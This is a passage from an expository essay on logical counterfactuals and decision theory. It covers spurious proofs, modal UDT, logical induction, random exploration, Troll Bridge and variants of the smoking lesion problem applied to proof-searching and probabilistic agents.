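Attempts to find one ran into the same problem with search order. Slepnev had considered an agent that looks for a function of its action that provably equals the world program's output, then picks the action that maximises this function. In Newcomb's problem, the agent might first find the function that always returns 1,000. It would conclude that its choice makes no difference, take both boxes and get a thousand dollars, which makes the function correct.

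The diagonal step also deals only with proofs in the agent's own formal system, but an agent can learn what it will do in other ways. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it will select just before it decides, and never at any other time. Someone with its brain scans can then demonstrate that it will select 5. If the agent sees the scans and the diagonal step ignores them, the agent knows what the step was supposed to keep it from knowing. If the step responds to them, the agent takes the $10, and the scans no longer show that it will select 5.

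### A world that penalises provable refusal

Even with the repair, an agent can have exactly one provable utility for each action and still choose badly. One example is modal UDT, a version of the proof-searching agent written in provability logic, a simple formal language for statements about what a system can prove. Modal UDT checks utilities from the highest down, going through the actions in order for each utility, and acts on the first proof it finds. This search order means it needs no separate diagonal step.

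In this world, action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Action 1 looks better because if the agent takes it and PA is sound, PA can't have proved that it doesn't, so the agent gets 10. A program whose only instruction is to take action 1 gets 10.

Modal UDT takes action 2. Let K be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it does not take action 1". The argument again uses Löb's theorem:

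1. Suppose PA proves K. Action 1 yields 0 whenever PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, so PA also proves that action 1 yields 0.
2. Suppose, in addition, that the agent takes action 1. It must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5. Otherwise it would have reached the easy proof that action 2 yields 5, and would have taken action 2.
3. PA has now proved two different utilities for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.

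Steps 2 and 3 show that if K is provable, then K is true. PA can verify this, so by Löb's theorem it proves K, along with the statement that action 1 yields 0. If the agent did take action 1, K would imply that PA had proved a falsehood. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5.

The reason lies in how the agent reasons about an action that it will not take. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Its axioms therefore have unintended interpretations, called nonstandard models, in which PA seems to prove falsehoods. A sentence is provable in PA exactly when it holds in every model, so when the agent asks what action 1 would yield, it is in effect looking at the models in which it takes action 1. In this problem, the only such models are ones in which PA "proves" that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the agent takes it because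 of that "proof". The world program changes the payoff in exactly those models. The lesion program doesn't have this problem, because smoking yields the same amount in every model.

One defence is that the problem is unfair, because it rewards the agent for what PA can prove about it as well as for what it does. In a simpler kind of unfair problem, which can be designed for any agent, the world punishes whoever chooses as that agent does. That agent always fails there, even though a different agent could succeed. But it had no better option, because the world would have punished whatever it chose, whereas the agent in the modal UDT problem intuitively did have a better option.

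The failure also occurs without warning. If a world rewards action 1 only when PA is consistent, an agent that uses PA will find no proof of what action 1 yields, so its designer can tell that something is missing. In the modal UDT problem, PA proves exactly one utility for each action, as it would in a well-behaved case. The argument does not apply to an agent with a stronger proof system if the world program still refers to PA, but one can write a matching problem for the stronger system.

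### The consistency of arithmetic and the length of proofs

Proof length might distinguish spurious proofs from honest ones if spurious proofs are roundabout and honest ones direct. A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested treating a sentence "if P then Q" as silly if the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

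Scott Garrabrant later proposed a more cautious conjecture at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. The conjecture is that when "if P then Q" has a much shorter proof than "if P then not Q", Q really is what would happen if P were true. He did not define "much shorter" or "really" exactly. The participants expected to refute the conjecture quickly but at first failed.

Sam Eisenstat then refuted it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, action 2 always yields 5, while action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

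PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, so action 1 ought to yield 10. But PA proves that action 1 yields 0. Suppose, within PA, that the agent takes action 1 and the result is not 0. The result must then be 10, so PA is consistent. The agent's code makes it take action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA can verify that such a proof leads the agent to take action 1, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1. Since PA is consistent, PA can't also prove that action 1 yields 0.

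This last claim means that adding the original supposition to PA produces no contradiction. So PA together with the supposition proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. PA therefore refutes the supposition; that is, it proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent finds no proof that it can get 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5.

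PA does not prove the opposite, that action 1 yields something other than 0. In models where PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. Garrabrant's conjecture then implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent. It's hard to believe that choosing the other action would have made arithmetic inconsistent.

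PA's inability to prove its own consistency doesn't justify the conclusion, even if counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows. It would explain why an agent was unsure whether action 1 yields 10 or 0, but not why reasoning in PA gives 0, as if the agent's choice controlled whether arithmetic was consistent.

Eisenstat traces the mistake to a step that runs "causally backwards". The proof search causes the agent's action, but the argument starts from the action and infers that the search must have succeeded. This inference is logically valid, but an uninformed EDT agent reasons the same way when it infers the lesion from smoking. CDT avoids the inference by deleting the causal arrow into the act, but nobody has a good equivalent for proofs.

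The counterexample still works when both sentences are provable. Suppose the agent only searches proofs up to a maximum length. The spurious proof that action 1 yields 0 stays short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of the maximum. PA can now also prove that action 1 yields 10. The proof traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2, so the sentence is true because its premise is false. But any proof of this sentence must be longer than the maximum, because the agent would take action 1 if it found one. The spurious proof is therefore much shorter. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a revised conjecture, based on a measure of distance between axioms and statements, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well. The later Troll Bridge problem uses a similar argument against agents that work with probabilities.

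## Agents that assign probabilities to their own action

An agent that works with probabilities does not have to prove what each action yields. Christiano's version of the smoking lesion relied on an agent that conditions on each output while still unsure which one it will return. Dai's mathematical intuition could work the same way, but neither Christiano nor Dai said where the probabilities come from.

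### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that can supply an agent's probabilities for its own action. The algorithm receives a slow stream of theorems from a proof search and assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about what a program will output. It revises these probabilities at each time step.

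The probabilities act as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means the algorithm will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such stream of theorems.

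A logical inductor learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that some remote digit of π is a 7. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical, because it wastes computing resources and its guarantees hold only in the long run. A logical inductor does not make decisions, so a programmer has to add a rule that compares conditional expected utilities.

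An agent built this way gradually learns what it will do. Suppose it faces the smoking lesion every day, with a new 50% chance of a lesion each time, and always refrains. A trader could buy a share every day in the sentence "the agent refrains today". If the price stayed below 99 cents, the trader would gain more than a cent a day for ever. Logical induction rules that out, so the price approaches $1. The same argument applies to any pattern in the agent's behaviour that an efficient calculation can identify.

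### The value of an act the agent never takes

EDT divides by the probability of smoking, which approaches 0 as the probability of refraining approaches 1. Suppose the probability of smoking is one in a million. If "I smoke and get cancer" has a probability of one in two million, smoking carries a 50% risk of cancer and is worth 10 − 50 = −40. Refraining is worth −50 on average, so the agent should smoke. But if "I smoke and get cancer" has a probability of one in a million, cancer looks certain given smoking, and smoking is worth 10 − 100 = −90. The agent then refrains, so an error of one in two million is enough to change the decision.

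This error is the probabilistic counterpart of a spurious proof, and traders have little reason to correct it. A trader who thinks the agent is too pessimistic about smoking can bet on what happens if it smokes, but the bet is void every day the agent refrains. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent only sees the results of refraining. It can accurately predict everything that happens to it and still be badly wrong about smoking.

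### Exploring at random

One remedy is to make the agent act at random on a small fraction of days. This works well in the smoking lesion problem. The agent's choice on those days is independent of the lesion, so the lesion is present half the times the agent smokes, and the agent learns that smoking yields −40 on average. It then switches to smoking.

Exploration can be dangerous, however. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, Garrabrant points out that an agent can't be reset, and that exploring will sometimes lead it to do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. He suggests that it could explore very rarely and learn instead by simulating worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. But this works only if the environment isn't also learning from those worlds. Otherwise the environment might punish the agent in one world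 for what it did in another.

Exploration also measures what happens when the agent takes an act by accident, which may differ from what happens when it decides to take it. An example adapted from Garrabrant shows this. Two copies of a program each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Suppose both normally take the $5, but each independently takes the $10 by accident 1% of the time. When one copy takes the $10, the other has almost always taken the $5, so taking the $10 yields 10 cents on average, while taking the $5 yields $4.95. Both copies learn to keep taking the $5, although they would get $10 each if they both decided to take the $10.

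In another of his examples, the agent and its opponent each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if they match. The opponent can predict how likely the agent is to choose heads, but not which side it will choose. If the agent chooses heads 10% of the time, the opponent always chooses heads, so the agent wins whenever it chooses heads. If the agent then concludes that heads is the better choice and starts choosing it 90% of the time, the opponent switches to tails, and heads always loses. The agent does best by choosing each side half the time, but it can't learn this by comparing the average results of heads and tails.

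A commenter proposed an infinitesimal chance of exploring, which would keep the conditional values defined without the agent ever exploring. Garrabrant replied that this relies on private random bits that affect only the agent's action. Whoever provides those bits has already decided what else changes when the action changes, which Garrabrant thinks amounts to implementing CDT.

### Conditioning on acts of probability zero

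In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) continues to defend EDT but counts the problem of conditioning on an impossible event as an important argument for CDT. Jessica Taylor suggested treating a probability conditional on such an event as a limit.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* develops this approach. It considers a series of agents, each of which takes every act with some positive probability but explores less than the one before. In the five-and-ten problem, every agent in the series gets $10 whenever it takes the $10, so the value of that act is 10 for all of them and in the limit. An agent that never explores can use this limiting value. The post defines the limiting value with a "conditional oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about conditional probabilities, even for programs that use the device themselves. It also proves that a consistent conditional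 oracle exists.

The limit can depend on why the rare acts happen. Suppose an agent has read its code, gives the lesion a probability of 0.8, and normally smokes. If it is equally likely to refrain by accident with or without the lesion, refraining is worth −74 however rare the accidents are. If the lesion makes these accidents 16 times less likely, only 20% of them involve a lesion, and refraining is worth −26, again however rare they are. The limit exists in both cases, but someone has to decide which kind of accident the agent should consider.

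The discussion of *Dutch-Booking CDT* includes a case where conditioning on one's own action goes wrong. An agent expects to take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray has hit it. Conditional on going right, it expects to be damaged, so it avoids that path even if the path itself is better. *Dutch-Booking CDT* itself argues that a bookmaker can profit from a CDT agent whose causal and conditional estimates differ, but accepts that this argument doesn't apply to acts of probability zero. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski says his main reason for favouring the view that CDT and EDT agree was the lack of other proposals about logical counterfactuals.

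In *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014), the philosopher Wayne Myrvold reviews attempts to define probabilities conditional on events of probability zero and concludes that they usually aren't worth the trouble. The example with the 16-fold difference supports this conclusion, at least when nobody knows what would cause the exception.

### Testing acts by what they promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what an untaken act would have yielded. Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The theory makes two demands:

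- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not on average exceed the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in these tests grows without limit.

Together, these demands can correct an agent that is wrongly pessimistic about smoking. On a scale where −100 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, refraining yields about 0.45 on average and smoking about 0.55. A hypothesis that recommends smoking and promises 0.5 promises more than the agent gets by refraining, so the agent has to test it. If the lesion doesn't influence when the agent runs these tests, they yield 0.55 on average. This is more than the hypothesis promised, so the agent must eventually raise its estimate to at least 0.5.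 Its average reward must then be at least that high, which requires smoking at least about half the time. Hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.55 move the agent closer to always smoking.

Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss a problem in which an agent that is confident of its choice has reason to choose differently. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and otherwise 0. An ideal reasoner that knew it would choose the first option would prefer the second, and if it knew it would choose the second, it would prefer the first. It therefore cannot both have correct beliefs and act on them. Their bounded agent tests the hypothesis that the second option will pay 1, and gets 0 every time. It learns to choose the first option and to expect 0.5. The second option's value when the agent doesn't take it is irrelevant, because the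 agent never receives that reward.

If hypotheses keep predicting higher rewards than this agent expects, it has to keep testing them forever, so irreversible acts remain a danger. It also learns to maximise only its present reward, ignoring the effects on later problems. The theory does little to narrow down the outcome when several such agents interact. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could guarantee itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, this allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

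### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a problem that is hard for agents that use probabilities, even if they have already learned from experience what an act yields. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up with the agent on it only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

For a proof-searching agent, the bad reason is an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic (PA). Such an agent doesn't cross, which is understandable because it can't prove that PA is consistent and can't weigh a small risk. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to weigh the risk, and with these payoffs it should cross if it assigns a probability below 50% to an explosion.

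Suppose the agent is certain of everything that PA proves, and follows these rules in order:

1. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses.
2. If its probability of staying is 0, it stays.
3. Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher conditional expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are a probabilistic form of the diagonal step. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of rule 1. The agent can then reason about itself within PA:

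1. Suppose PA proves that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Suppose also that I cross. I can't have done so under rule 3, because I would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So I must have crossed under rule 1.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10. The agent is certain of this, so it stays.

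The agent stays because the proof makes it certain of the explosion, not because it has weighed the risk. It would stay even if an explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit, whereas an agent that weighed the risk would then cross unless it thought an explosion was more than 99.99999% likely. Letting the agent cross when the two utilities are equal doesn't help, because the troll can also treat a tie as a bad reason to cross.

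The problem resembles the smoking lesion. A hidden fault would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, so the agent treats crossing as evidence of the fault. In the smoking lesion, the agent could remove this kind of evidence by reading its own code. But here the argument depends on the agent having read its code, because that is how it knows only rule 1 could have made it cross.

Random exploration doesn't solve the problem either if the troll treats exploration as another bad reason to cross. Demski has argued that an agent based on logical induction could cross for a long time, collecting 10 units each time, then find the proof and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards can avoid this if it starts out expecting crossing to go well. It crosses, gets the reward it expected and keeps crossing, because it never looks for the proof.

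### Whether the agent is wrong to stay

One commenter argued that the proof-searching agent's reasoning is perfectly sane. If it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up. Another commenter added that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, and that anyone who knew its code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion.

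Demski accepts that an outside observer could reason this way, but doubts that an agent should do so while deciding. He compares it to a chess player who can sacrifice her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that usually only poor players put their queen in danger, and that one would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the sacrifice. She has judged the move by what it would reveal about her before working out what it would achieve. A poor player might sensibly distrust queen sacrifices in general, but she shouldn't count the move as new evidence that she is a poor player and reject it for that reason.

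The defence is stronger for the proof-searching agent, which acts only on what it can prove. The agent that assigns probabilities had no independent reason to think an explosion was certain. "If I cross, I get −10" is true of it only because it doesn't cross, like the conclusion of the spurious proof about the $10. A program whose only instruction is to cross would get 10 units, because it would not be crossing under rule 1. This seems a good reason to blame the agent's design, even if every step of its reasoning is valid.

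How the design should change is less clear. Another commenter suggested the agent could note that it is usually reasonable, decide to cross, and stop thinking before it finds the proof. A related proposal loosens the link between proofs and probabilities, so that the agent doesn't become certain of a statement as soon as it proves it. This can block step 2, which relies on the agent's full confidence that crossing yields −10. Demski finds this proposal unprincipled, because strengthening the link would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse. Removing the diagonal step would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent.

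### Predictions that make themselves true

Even an accurate self-prediction may not settle what the agent should do. Suppose a program smokes if it assigns more than 50% probability to smoking, and otherwise refrains. It will smoke if it starts out 99% confident that it will smoke, and refrain if it starts out 99% confident that it will refrain. Both predictions are accurate, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the one that leads to the better result.

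*On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of a person whose belief about whether they can improve may confirm itself, because confidence can lead them to put in the effort and become competent, while doubt can lead them to give up. Löb's theorem can have the same effect on an agent that reasons in PA, as it did in the five-and-ten problem. The post suggests that the agent's real decision is which of these self-confirming beliefs to adopt, and that it should choose the most useful one.

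This is attractive, but to compare the beliefs the agent must ask what would happen if it adopted one it will not adopt. That brings back the original problem of logical counterfactuals, and the post's author admits to having no account of them. A commenter objected that someone who knows exactly how a chess program will move can still ask what would happen if it moved differently. The author replied that this works only if the reasoner is limited in what it can deduce or how certain it can be.

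### Recent work on self-predicting agents

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn to predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent assigns probabilities to possible "universes", which are complete descriptions of the agent and its surroundings, and updates these probabilities based on what it sees and does. The agents choose much as EDT recommends, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

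The main results of Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give the real universe positive probability at the start. A classic theorem then implies that the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that several such agents will come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

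This doesn't seem to solve the problem of the untaken act. The convergence theorem covers events that actually occur, and conditional probabilities are still undefined after a history of probability zero. An agent can therefore predict its own behaviour accurately but underestimate an alternative it never tries, and its policy will still be best according to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to prove convergence to an equilibrium based on the true correlations.

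They also construct agents that assign positive probability to every computable universe, and more to simpler ones, and that can reason consistently about others like themselves. They prove that such an agent always starts out treating its own policy as carrying some information about its environment. This is because a universe with similar agents in it has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different. In a common-cause problem, this agent would begin by assuming some correlation between its act and the world, and would have to learn from further evidence whether the correlation matters to its choice. It doesn't need to see any source code, so it may not have the evidence that removed the correlation in Christiano's example.

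In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that conditions on its own actions would want to change its policy. Their version of UDT 1.0 conditions on a sentence that amounts to "I do this", which works as long as the agent doesn't already know its policy.

They prove that such an agent never strictly prefers an act that modifies its policy, given two assumptions. The first is that utility depends only on how the agent effectively behaves, so modifying itself to behave in some way gives no more utility than behaving that way. The second is that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's acts to be at least as good as its own. This rules out failures like UDT 1.0's in the choice between $10 and $20.

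Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches and call the second assumption "bold and unjustifiable", because it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions. They also prove a similar result for UDT 1.1 from the first assumption alone. But a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision it can't yet predict.

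## When the lesion acts on the code or the agent does not know its code

An agent's code makes smoking uninformative about the lesion only if the agent knows the code and the lesion works through it. Some critics of the smoking lesion problem think that specifying how the lesion works leaves no problem for the code to solve.

### Whether the problem makes sense

According to the story, people with the lesion smoke more often than people without it. The story is also supposed to test EDT, so Susan has to follow EDT. But EDT makes a single recommendation for her situation, and everyone in that situation who follows EDT will act on it, with or without the lesion. The lesion then makes no difference to whether such people smoke, which contradicts the story. Demski calls the problem ill-posed for this reason in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post that tries to repair it. (A "steelman" is the strongest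 version of an argument that one can construct.)

The contradiction disappears if the lesion changes the decision algorithm, but then people with the lesion do not follow EDT, so their smoking is not evidence for or against EDT. Suppose the lesion replaces EDT with a program that always smokes. An agent that knows it is running EDT can infer that it has no lesion. Its risk of cancer is 10% whatever it does, so smoking is worth 0, refraining is worth −10, and it smokes. The lesion could also leave the algorithm unchanged but sometimes override it. A LessWrong participant pointed out that in this case the algorithm doesn't fully control whether Susan smokes, so it is wrong to describe smoking as the algorithm's decision.

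Critics have used Egan's Murder Lesion example against FDT. In it, a lesion makes people both attempt murder and shoot badly. Levinstein and Soares make a related complaint about this example in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where they argue that FDT gives the right answer when the case is "correctly spelled out".

If the lesion gives some EDT agents a desire to smoke and they know their desires, the charge doesn't apply, but the tickle defence works for them. A counterexample to EDT therefore needs a lesion that changes what EDT agents do without their knowing how it has changed them.

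### Robots that don't know what they want

Demski's repair uses robots with two separate parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs about the world and has no information about its utility function. The other part combines those beliefs with the utility function to calculate the value of each act. The robot can't read its source code, and the belief part has no access to the calculation. So although the robot uses its utility function in every decision, it can learn what that function is only by observing its own actions.

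A factory has produced two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10. Indifferent robots value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke, and leaves the other robots alone. The robots know all this but have never seen the list. Each type assigns these utilities:

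| | Smokes, destroyed | Smokes, survives | Refrains, destroyed | Refrains, survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover | −90 | 10 | −100 | 0 |
| Indifferent robot | −101 | −1 | −100 | 0 |

A CDT robot puts its chance of destruction at 0.5 whichever act it considers. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 50 = −40 and refraining is worth −50, the same values CDT gave for Susan. For an indifferent robot, smoking is worth −51 and refraining is worth −50, so only the smoke-lovers smoke.

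An EDT robot treats smoking as evidence about its type. Let *g* be the difference between the probability that a robot is a smoke-lover given that it smokes and the same probability given that it refrains. For a smoke-lover,

value of smoking − value of refraining = 10 − 100*g*

so it smokes only if *g* is below 0.1. (Susan's threshold was 0.125, because the lesion raised her risk of cancer by 80 percentage points, whereas being a smoke-lover raises a robot's risk of destruction by 100.)

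To keep the probabilities defined, Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. If all smoke-lovers smoked and indifferent robots smoked only by accident, nearly every smoker would be a smoke-lover and nearly every refrainer would be indifferent. Smoking would be worth about −90 to a smoke-lover and refraining about 0, so the smoke-lovers would stop. But if every robot smoked only by accident, smoking would not be evidence of being a smoke-lover, and the smoke-lovers would start again.

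The equilibrium is in between, where smoking and refraining are equally good for a smoke-lover. In a population that is half smoke-lovers, this happens when 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, which makes both acts worth −50. If one in a thousand indifferent robots smokes by accident, about 1.5 in a thousand smoke-lovers will smoke. Demski suggests that slight noise in the robots' calculations could keep the rate at this level.

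The hunter destroys every smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so the EDT robots gain nothing by giving up smoking. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT end up with −90, and those that follow EDT almost always end up with −100.

One commenter used algebra and a short simulation to show that the result depends on the share of smoke-lovers in the population, *n*. If *n* is below 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke only slightly more often than chance, as in Demski's version. If *n* is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/*n*, which is about 53% when *n* is 0.95 and about 91% when *n* is 0.99. In such a population, even a robot that refrains is probably a smoke-lover, so refraining offers it little reassurance. EDT's mistake therefore shrinks as smoke-lovers become more common, and disappears only when every robot is one.

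### Choosing a policy in advance

Before this example, Demski had found it plausible that an updateless agent could solve every problem that seemed to need causal reasoning, even if it chose its policy using EDT. Choosing a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does, helps when an agent would do better by ignoring something it has observed, but the robots have observed nothing that bears on their type. Even on its first day, a smoke-lover evaluates policies with a utility function that favours smoking, so adopting a policy of smoking is as much evidence about its type as smoking is.

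This weakens the case for using updateless EDT as a substitute for FDT. The two theories differ on the robots' problem, which is well defined, whereas MacDermott and colleagues thought they differed only on problems that might not be. An FDT smoke-lover would smoke, because the output of its decision procedure has no effect on the hunter's list.

Another commenter suggested that robots of both types could rewrite themselves as CDT agents that look up their true utility function when they need it. If both types did this, rewriting would not reveal a robot's type. Demski replied that indifferent robots would not want to. As far as an indifferent robot knows, it may be a smoke-lover, in which case its new program would smoke. If rewriting gave no evidence, a smoke-lover would expect to gain 5 units from it, while an indifferent robot would expect to lose half a unit. Only smoke-lovers would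 then rewrite themselves, so rewriting would become evidence of being one. An indifferent robot could instead write its dislike of smoking directly into the new program, but that would also reveal its type. The commenter accepted this reply.

### Two utility functions in one calculation

Johannes Treutlein, a researcher who defends EDT, thinks the mistake is in the robots' equation. When a smoke-lover considers that it might be an indifferent robot, it still values smoking in that case at 10. But if it were an indifferent robot, it would value smoking at −1. He argues that a robot unsure of its utility function should use each function only in the case where it is the robot's own:

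value of an act = P(smoke-lover | act) × (its value to a smoke-lover) + P(indifferent | act) × (its value to an indifferent robot)

Both types now do the same calculation and reach the same decision, so the act is no longer evidence about the robot's type. With equal numbers of each type, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining is worth −50, so every robot smokes.

This removes the conflict between EDT and CDT, but the indifferent robots now smoke too and lose a unit each. Under Demski's equation, CDT robots of both types chose the action that was better for them. Treutlein's equation is more consistent, but it stops a robot from using the only information its decision part has about its utility function.

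Treutlein also used Demski's equation to construct a case against CDT. The hunter still destroys the smoke-lovers, but the robots no longer care whether they survive. A smoke-lover enjoys smoking, which is worth 10, but if it survives it later falls ill and loses 100, for a total of −90. An indifferent robot loses 100 by smoking either way. Refraining is worth 0 to everyone. A CDT smoke-lover calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that no indifferent robot would smoke, so if it smokes it must be a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy. It smokes and gets 10.

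EDT's success here depends on the robots not smoking by accident too often. If the smoke-lovers at first smoke only by accident, as the indifferent robots do, then smoking is no evidence of which kind a robot is, EDT also calculates −40, and no robot starts smoking on purpose. So EDT has two equilibria, and it beats CDT in only one of them.

A commenter defended CDT's answer with a different story that has the same payoffs. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, and nobody can tell which kind they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. If most people are evil, someone who is good without knowing it seems right to leave the sword alone. Real people could notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding the sword and infer that they were good, but that feeling is evidence that the story leaves out.

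CDT's caution looks reasonable in the sword story, but the good person's preference for heroic deeds is already part of the calculation, and only the division between beliefs and preferences prevents that person from learning from it. Everyone in this discussion agrees that an agent that can notice its preferences should use them as evidence. They disagree only about what an agent should do if it can't notice them, and it is hard to have confident intuitions about such an agent.

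Demski looked for a rule that would handle both cases. Under his rule, the agent updates on an act as evidence, then calculates how much better that act is than the alternative while holding the updated beliefs fixed. In the original case, smoking is worth 10 more than refraining for a robot that has just learned it is probably a smoke-lover. Treutlein showed that the rule fails in his own case. If *r* is the probability of being a smoke-lover given that one refrains, refraining beats smoking by 90 − 100*r*, while smoking, evaluated with the beliefs updated on smoking, beats refraining by at most 10. Since *r* is at most 0.5, the smoke-lover refrains. Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

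### How bad the design has to be

Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but uses them to illustrate a more general defence of CDT. If an agent could condition on every input to its decision, EDT and CDT would agree. Real agents often can't, and CDT makes up for this by deleting the connections that those inputs would have screened off. In a later post, Demski wrote that Treutlein's comment and other considerations had almost made him give up on CDT, but that further thought had brought him much closer to it again. He still held that EDT and CDT differ only when the agent can't observe some direct cause of its decision.

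One commenter on the original post tried to find an example with a more sensible agent. An agent can attempt a mission that is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. The chance of success looks like 50%, but the agent can first do a calculation that reduces its payoff by 10 and revises that estimate to either 1% or 99%. CDT recommends the calculation. Half the time the agent will find that the mission is too risky and decline it, and half the time it will make an attempt worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89, so the expected value is 44.5 − 10 = 34.5. An attempt without the calculation is worth −450.

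The commenter thought that EDT would sometimes skip the calculation, because an agent that only attempts missions the calculation has approved would take its own attempt as evidence of a 99% chance of success. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't done the calculation yet. The agent would also learn from its rare random attempts without the calculation how badly such attempts turn out. He compared the mistake to thinking that EDT recommends wagging a dog's tail to make the dog happy. A wagging tail is evidence of a happy dog, but not when someone is wagging it by hand.

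The commenter conceded that the example had conflated two ways of separating the action from the computation behind it, but thought it still helped show how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT differ. This seems a fair assessment of the robots too. They show that the tickle defence has to assume agents have access to their own preferences, but not that a competent designer would ever leave that access out.

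### Conclusions and impulses

The lesion might also take effect after the agent has finished thinking. A participant in a LessWrong discussion described an agent that reaches a conclusion by EDT and usually follows it, but sometimes acts on impulse. The act may then be evidence about various influences on the impulse. The participant argued that the agent should treat its reasoning as choosing the conclusion, not the final act.

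The choice between these descriptions can change the answer. Suppose Susan acts on impulse 20% of the time, and that her impulse is always to smoke if she has the lesion and never to smoke if she doesn't. Suppose also that the lesion has no effect on her reasoning, and that she thinks she is equally likely to reach either conclusion. She will then smoke with probability 0.6 if she has the lesion and 0.4 if she doesn't. With a prior of 0.5, her probability for the lesion is 0.6 given that she smokes and 0.4 given that she refrains. Conditioning on the final act gives

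smoking: 10 − 58 = −48

refraining: −42

and she refrains. If she conditions on her conclusion instead, the probability of the lesion is 0.5 in both cases. Concluding that she should smoke makes her overall chance of smoking 90%, and concluding that she should refrain makes it 10%. This gives

concluding "smoke": 9 − 50 = −41

concluding "refrain": 1 − 50 = −49

and she should conclude in favour of smoking.

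Conditioning on the conclusion seems right, because her reasoning can't produce an impulse. It also answers part of the objection that the problem is ill-posed, since the lesion can influence how often people smoke even if they all follow EDT. But it changes the definition of EDT, which refers to performing an act. The revised rule is close to Christiano's, which conditions on what the agent's algorithm returns.

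The revised rule helps only when the lesion does not affect the agent's reasoning, so it does not help Demski's robots. A smoke-lover's utility function is part of the reasoning that leads to its conclusion, so the conclusion is as much evidence about the robot's type as the act is.

### Logical facts as common causes

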